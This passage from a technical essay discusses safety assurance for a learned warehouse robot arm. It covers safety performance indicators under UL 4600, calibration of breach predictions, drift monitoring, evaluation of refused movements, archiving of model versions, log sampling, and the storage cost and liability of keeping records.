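Whether 0.12 per cent is good enough depends on what the safety case claims. The safety standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to judge this. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise their argument. A measurement without a threshold or a claim is only a performance figure. According to UL (2023), the current edition, from March 2023, covers vehicles that can operate autonomously. It therefore does not cover an arm bolted to the floor, but the method works for the arm too.

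For the arm, the claim might be that fewer than 0.2 per cent of permitted movements lead to a breach. The measured rate meets this threshold, but the upper end of its interval does not. Before they see the data, the developers should decide whether the claim applies to the measured rate or the upper end. The upper end is the better choice for equipment that works next to people. If they go on to record 24 breaches in 20,000 movements, the measured rate is unchanged, but the upper end falls to 0.18 per cent, which meets the threshold.

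Frequent updates make it difficult to collect that many movements. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Koopman (2025), lists software updates and changes in the surroundings among the factors that can invalidate earlier experience. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new release has halved the rate from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent, developers need about 39,000 movements with each version. If they replace the weights every week, they may never collect enough movements to tell whether the robot is getting safer.

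Other indicators give results sooner because the events are more common. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, suggests counting how often a fallback steps in and how often it works. He also proposes comparing redundant sensors to estimate missed detections without waiting for an accident. For the arm, developers would count how often the scanner detects a person whom the planner's starting state puts somewhere else or leaves out. Another of his indicators is an object that flickers between classes, as happened repeatedly in the software of Uber's test car before the crash in Tempe.

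A measurement can also change the risk estimate. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements to the risk model behind a safety case, using an aircraft that taxis autonomously as its example. If the warehouse's hazard analysis assumed that someone steps into the arm's path once in 1,000 movements and the log shows nine times in 1,000, the estimated risk rises ninefold if everything else stays the same. The safety layer may have worked every time, but it now has to fail one-ninth as often to keep the risk at the level in the safety case.

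### Calibration

The record gives the predicted probability of a breach as 0.02 per cent. Developers can check such a number only over many cases. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often breaches occur. Developers test this by grouping movements by predicted probability and comparing the predictions in each group with its actual breach rate. For the 10,000 permitted movements, the result might be as follows.

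| Predicted probability of a breach | Average | Movements | Expected breaches | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0.02% | 9,000 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.3% | 900 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1% to 5% | 2% | 100 | 2.0 | 2 |
| All | | 10,000 | 6.5 | 12 |

The model's risk estimates are about right where it predicts some risk and too low where it predicts almost none. If the model were calibrated, seven or more breaches would occur in the top row only about once in 400 such tests. Developers who rely on the prediction to decide when the arm should slow down will miss most of the dangerous movements, because 7 of the 12 are in the group with the lowest predicted risk. This is the predictive safety illusion that Liu and colleagues describe.

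A common summary, the expected calibration error, hides the problem. It averages the gap between predicted and actual rates over all movements:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k-f_k\rvert,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of movements in group $k$, $N$ the total, $p_k$ the average prediction and $f_k$ the share that led to a breach. Here it comes to about 0.055 percentage points, which looks excellent, although the model underestimates the risk in its largest group by a factor of four. For rare events, the table is more informative than the average.

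Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every movement a probability of 0.12 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on these data, but it could not distinguish a movement towards a worker from one towards a wall.

### Drift from the approved state

A false-safe rate describes the past few weeks. Eide and Holt propose measuring drift continuously in *ARC-2*, and they distinguish changes in the model, its capabilities, its task performance, and its surroundings. In the warehouse, these could be, respectively, a new hash for the weights, a worse score for locating people, more refusals per shift, and new shelves that send workers along a different route.

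If the surroundings change, they propose a new approval or a new description of the permitted conditions. They would not restrict the robot for this, because the robot itself has not got worse. They are right about that, but the robot would keep working beside people during the review, and the evidence for its safety would come from a layout that no longer exists. Running it more slowly until the review is finished would be safer.

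Keeping the log separate from the robot's current status is a good idea. Nobody may edit the raw log, but the status, such as "approved for 0.5 m/s", can change as engineers learn more. A single bad reading does not lower the status until a second reading or a check of the sensor confirms it. Without this rule, each sensor fault would further restrict the robot until, after some years, it was allowed to do nothing. Collisions and excessive force trigger an immediate response, without waiting for confirmation.

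Such status readings take little space. Eide and Holt calculate that one reading per second for five years produces about 150 million entries for each kind of change. At 100 bytes each, that is about 15 GB, less than the arm's three stored futures take up in an eight-hour shift. However, they have not tested the proposal on any robot and give no rates of false alarms or missed problems.

### The harm that a blocked action would have done

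When the safety layer refuses a movement, there is no outcome to log, so nobody knows whether the arm would have hit a worker. If developers cannot tell justified refusals from needless ones, they cannot know whether the safety layer is too strict.

In this case, rerunning the blocked movement in the world model would wrongly make the refusal look needless. The model would again put the worker at 1.3 metres and predict a safe movement, repeating the error that made the refusal necessary.

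The scanner kept tracking the worker after the refusal, and the arm's planned path is known to within millimetres. Combining the two gives the calculated gap of 0.05 metres in the record, without using the world model. This assumes that the worker would have walked the same way if the arm had moved. That is nearly certain for about the first fifth of a second, because people need about that long to react. After 0.7 seconds it is doubtful, because the worker might have jumped back or, just as easily, stopped in surprise in the worst place. The record should therefore state how far ahead the calculation extends.

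Repeating the event physically is more convincing. After the shift, engineers can have a motorized dummy follow the worker's recorded track while the arm makes the refused movement. They could do this for a random sample of refusals, since hand-picked samples tend to contain the spectacular ones.

Statisticians would prefer to let a random share of refused movements go ahead in normal operation. This is too dangerous near people but acceptable for lesser hazards, such as when a learned filter refuses grasps because it predicts that the gripper will crush a cardboard box. If the arm carries out a random one in 20 of these grasps and crushes three boxes, the filter has probably prevented about 60, though with only three events the true number could be between about 12 and 175.

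### Old latent states after an update

Retraining the encoder changes what the numbers in a latent state mean, so after a year of updates most of the latent states in the log could be unreadable. The simplest protection is to store the readout's distances in metres at the time of the event, as the record does, because these stay readable for as long as the file exists. But they cover only what the developers chose to read out in 2027. If investigators later want to know whether the latent state represented the trolley, they need the original encoder and readout, so companies should keep every version that ran on a robot. Even if each version takes 16 GB, as RoboJEPA's weights do, a new one every week for five years adds up to about 4 TB, the same amount of storage that logging the three futures of one arm takes in eleven weeks of continuous work.

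Weights are useless without a program that can run them, and old programs can stop working on newer systems, so the company also needs to keep the software libraries and perhaps the type of graphics card. It can test each archived version regularly by rerunning 1,000 stored plans and checking that the planner chooses the same movements. A version that fails still has some value as evidence, but an investigator should know about the failure before relying on a rerun.

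Camera images stay useful longer than latent states because any future encoder can process them. Developers can use them to check whether the current version would have made the same mistake. The images also show workers, so the privacy rules limit how many a company may keep.

### The rare case that nobody stored

If a developer saves space by keeping full records only of refusals, breaches and plans for which the model reported high uncertainty, the log will lack a full record of any confident wrong prediction that led to no breach. This gap matters because the calibration table shows that a world model can be most wrong when it is most confident.

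Two further rules reduce the gap. The arm can keep everything from the last ten minutes, about 8 GB of predicted futures, and preserve it whenever an event occurs. This captures the lead-up to the event, including plans that looked ordinary at the time, but doesn't help with problems that never produce an event.

For those, the arm can store a random one per cent of its plans in full, which takes less than half a gigabyte an hour. If the model loses track of a person in one plan out of 100,000, then at 18,000 plans an hour this happens about every five and a half hours, and the sample records about one case in a hundred. One arm would need nearly 1,700 hours of work for a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one case, while twenty arms would need about 83 hours each. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a fleet, but a poor one for a single arm.

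The random sample also lets developers estimate the total number of errors. Every plan has the same chance of entering the sample, so they can multiply the number of errors they find in it by 100. They cannot do this with a collection of refusals and breaches, which doesn't show how often the model is wrong when no alarm goes off. Someone still has to find the errors in the stored plans, but comparing the scanner with the readout can automate most of that checking.

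### Cost and liability

Storing three futures and the camera images takes 5.8 GB an hour for each arm. A company with 100 arms that each work 2,000 hours a year would collect more than a petabyte annually. It can cut this sharply by deleting most ordinary plans after a week and keeping the refusals, the breaches and the random sample, as long as it meets the legal minimum retention periods. Paying engineers to read the records probably costs more than storing them, but a log with 90 unexamined refusals does not support a safety case and may undermine one.

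The company's lawyers may object to recording this much detail, because a company that records less has less to explain in court. The follow-up entry calls this event near miss 31. If a trolley also blocked the camera in most of the earlier near misses, the company did nothing, and the arm later injures somebody, the log will be the best evidence against the company.

However, the missing records would often have helped the company. Without them, it cannot show that the scanner worked, that the worker ran, or that a supplier's update caused the problem. Cruise's car recorded how it dragged the pedestrian, and the company got into trouble with its regulators because its reports left this out. Some of the liability is real however the records are stored, and a company can reduce it only by acting on what it records, which is also the main reason for asking it to keep the log.
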